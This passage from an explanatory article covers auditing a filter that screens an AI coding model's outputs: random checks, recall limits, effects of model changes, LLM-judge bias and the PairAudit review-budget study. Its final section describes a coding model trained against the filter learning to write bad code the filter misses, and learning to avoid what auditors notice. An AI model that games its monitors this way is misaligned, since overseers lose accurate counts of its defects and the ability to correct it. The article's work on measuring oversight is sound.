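In our example, about one in six reviews from the queue finds a bad output, while a random check of cleared outputs finds one about once in 5,900 checks. Moving reviews from the queue to random checks therefore means catching fewer bad outputs in exchange for information about how many are missed. The next table shows this tradeoff over a year for a team with 500 reviews a week. The last two columns apply if the random checks find nothing.

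| Random checks per week | Finds in the queue per week | Random checks per year | Upper limit on misses per week | Lowest likely recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 0 | None | Unknown |
| 25 | 82 | 1,300 | 230 | 27% |
| 50 | 77 | 2,600 | 115 | 42% |
| 100 | 69 | 5,200 | 57 | 59% |
| 250 | 43 | 13,000 | 23 | 78% |

The first 17 weekly checks of cleared code use spare reviews, because the queue is slightly shorter than the budget. With 25 checks a week, the experts find about one fewer defect a week, but after a year they still can't tell a filter with 83% recall from one with 30%. Measuring a good filter precisely this way takes so many reviews that there would be little point in having the filter.

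A few random checks are still worthwhile because they can expose a filter that has failed badly. If the filter cleared 900 bad outputs a week, 25 checks a week would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within three months. For a team like this, about 5% of the budget is a reasonable starting point, with planted defects used to measure recall more precisely. More random checks are worthwhile if the team is about to loosen a threshold or change its coding model, since the results could alter that decision. If bad outputs are so rare that the queue leaves many reviews unused, random checks displace almost no other reviews.

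### When the coding model changes

A new coding model can change both the share of bad outputs and the scores that a filter gives them. If the threshold stays the same, the queue can grow or shrink sharply, even if there are still 100 bad outputs a week.

| | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Queue | Finds from 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 83% | 0.4% | 483 | 83 |
| New model with unusual but sound code | 83% | 1.2% | 1,282 | 32 |
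| New model with tidy-looking code | 40% | 0.1% | 140 | 40 |

The team would immediately notice the overlong queue in the second row. The third row is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. The queue is short and precision has risen from 17% to 29%, but the filter now misses 60 bad outputs a week instead of 17. Filling the queue with the 500 highest-scoring outputs keeps its length constant, but the team still can't tell from this whether bad outputs still score near the top.

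Error rates measured on one model's work may also be wrong for another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction when language models grade other models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes one such judge that accepted right answers to biology questions more often than wrong ones, by 38 percentage points for one model but only 9 for another. Fiedler shows that applying the same error rates to both models can make the more accurate one look worse. A company that changes models should therefore measure its filter's recall again on the new model's code.

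Estimates from weighted random samples stay accurate on average when scores drift, because the weights depend only on each output's known chance of selection. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, severe drift left the average estimate within 0.3% of the true value but widened the confidence interval by 63%.

Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, used network intrusion data rather than code to test a way to spend a fixed review budget when new kinds of cases appear. They trained detectors without one type of attack, then added that attack to the test data and allowed reviewers to check 10% of the cases. The usual queue contained the cases with the least certain classifications, so it left out attacks that the detector had classified as normal traffic with high confidence.

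PairAudit proposes replacing up to a third of that queue with cases whose predictions look unusual beside those for related cases. Before making the change, it runs a small trial:

1. Pair each proposed case with one that it would replace.
2. Have reviewers label both cases in a random selection of pairs.
3. Adopt the rest of the exchange if it has at least a 95% chance of correcting more errors, and drop it if the chance falls below 5%. Otherwise, label more pairs, up to a limit.

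In the four main tests, the trial used 5% to 7% of the budget on average, and the final queue corrected between 21% and 77% more errors than the usual queue. In a separate test on data about physicists, the proposed exchange would have made the queue worse, and PairAudit dropped it after 66 labels. The usual queue corrected 1,120 errors and PairAudit corrected 23 fewer. Making the exchange without a trial would have corrected 257 fewer than the usual queue.

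However, an older ranking method corrected more errors overall in two of the four main tests. Tao and Jiang chose the tests retrospectively and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Errors were also common in their data, where 9% to 40% of reviews in the usual queue found one. A trial of this size couldn't compare two ways of searching our 99,517 cleared outputs, because nearly every pair would contain two good outputs. Their idea of testing a new queue on a small part of the budget before adopting it is still useful for code review.

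### Training a model against its own filter

A company might reduce bad outputs by penalising its coding model during training whenever the filter flags its work. The model can avoid the penalty by writing better code, but also by writing bad code that the filter doesn't recognise, as happened when Jiang and colleagues trained a model against a detector of cheating.

Such training also makes the filter unreliable for measuring how many bad outputs the model produces. Suppose the number of bad outputs in the queue falls from 83 to 10 a week. The model may now produce only 12 bad outputs, of which the filter still catches 83%, or it may still produce 100, of which the filter catches 10%. The queue count is the same in both cases. Tests using defects planted in the old model's style could also show 83% recall in both cases, because those defects lack whatever the new model has learned to do.

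To tell the two cases apart, the company needs evidence that wasn't used in training, such as expert labels on a random sample of cleared outputs. Pinterest similarly uses the labels from its daily samples only for measurement, not to act against content or users. If a company also trains on its audit labels, the model can learn to avoid whatever the auditors tend to notice, and the company will need new checks to find what the auditors miss.
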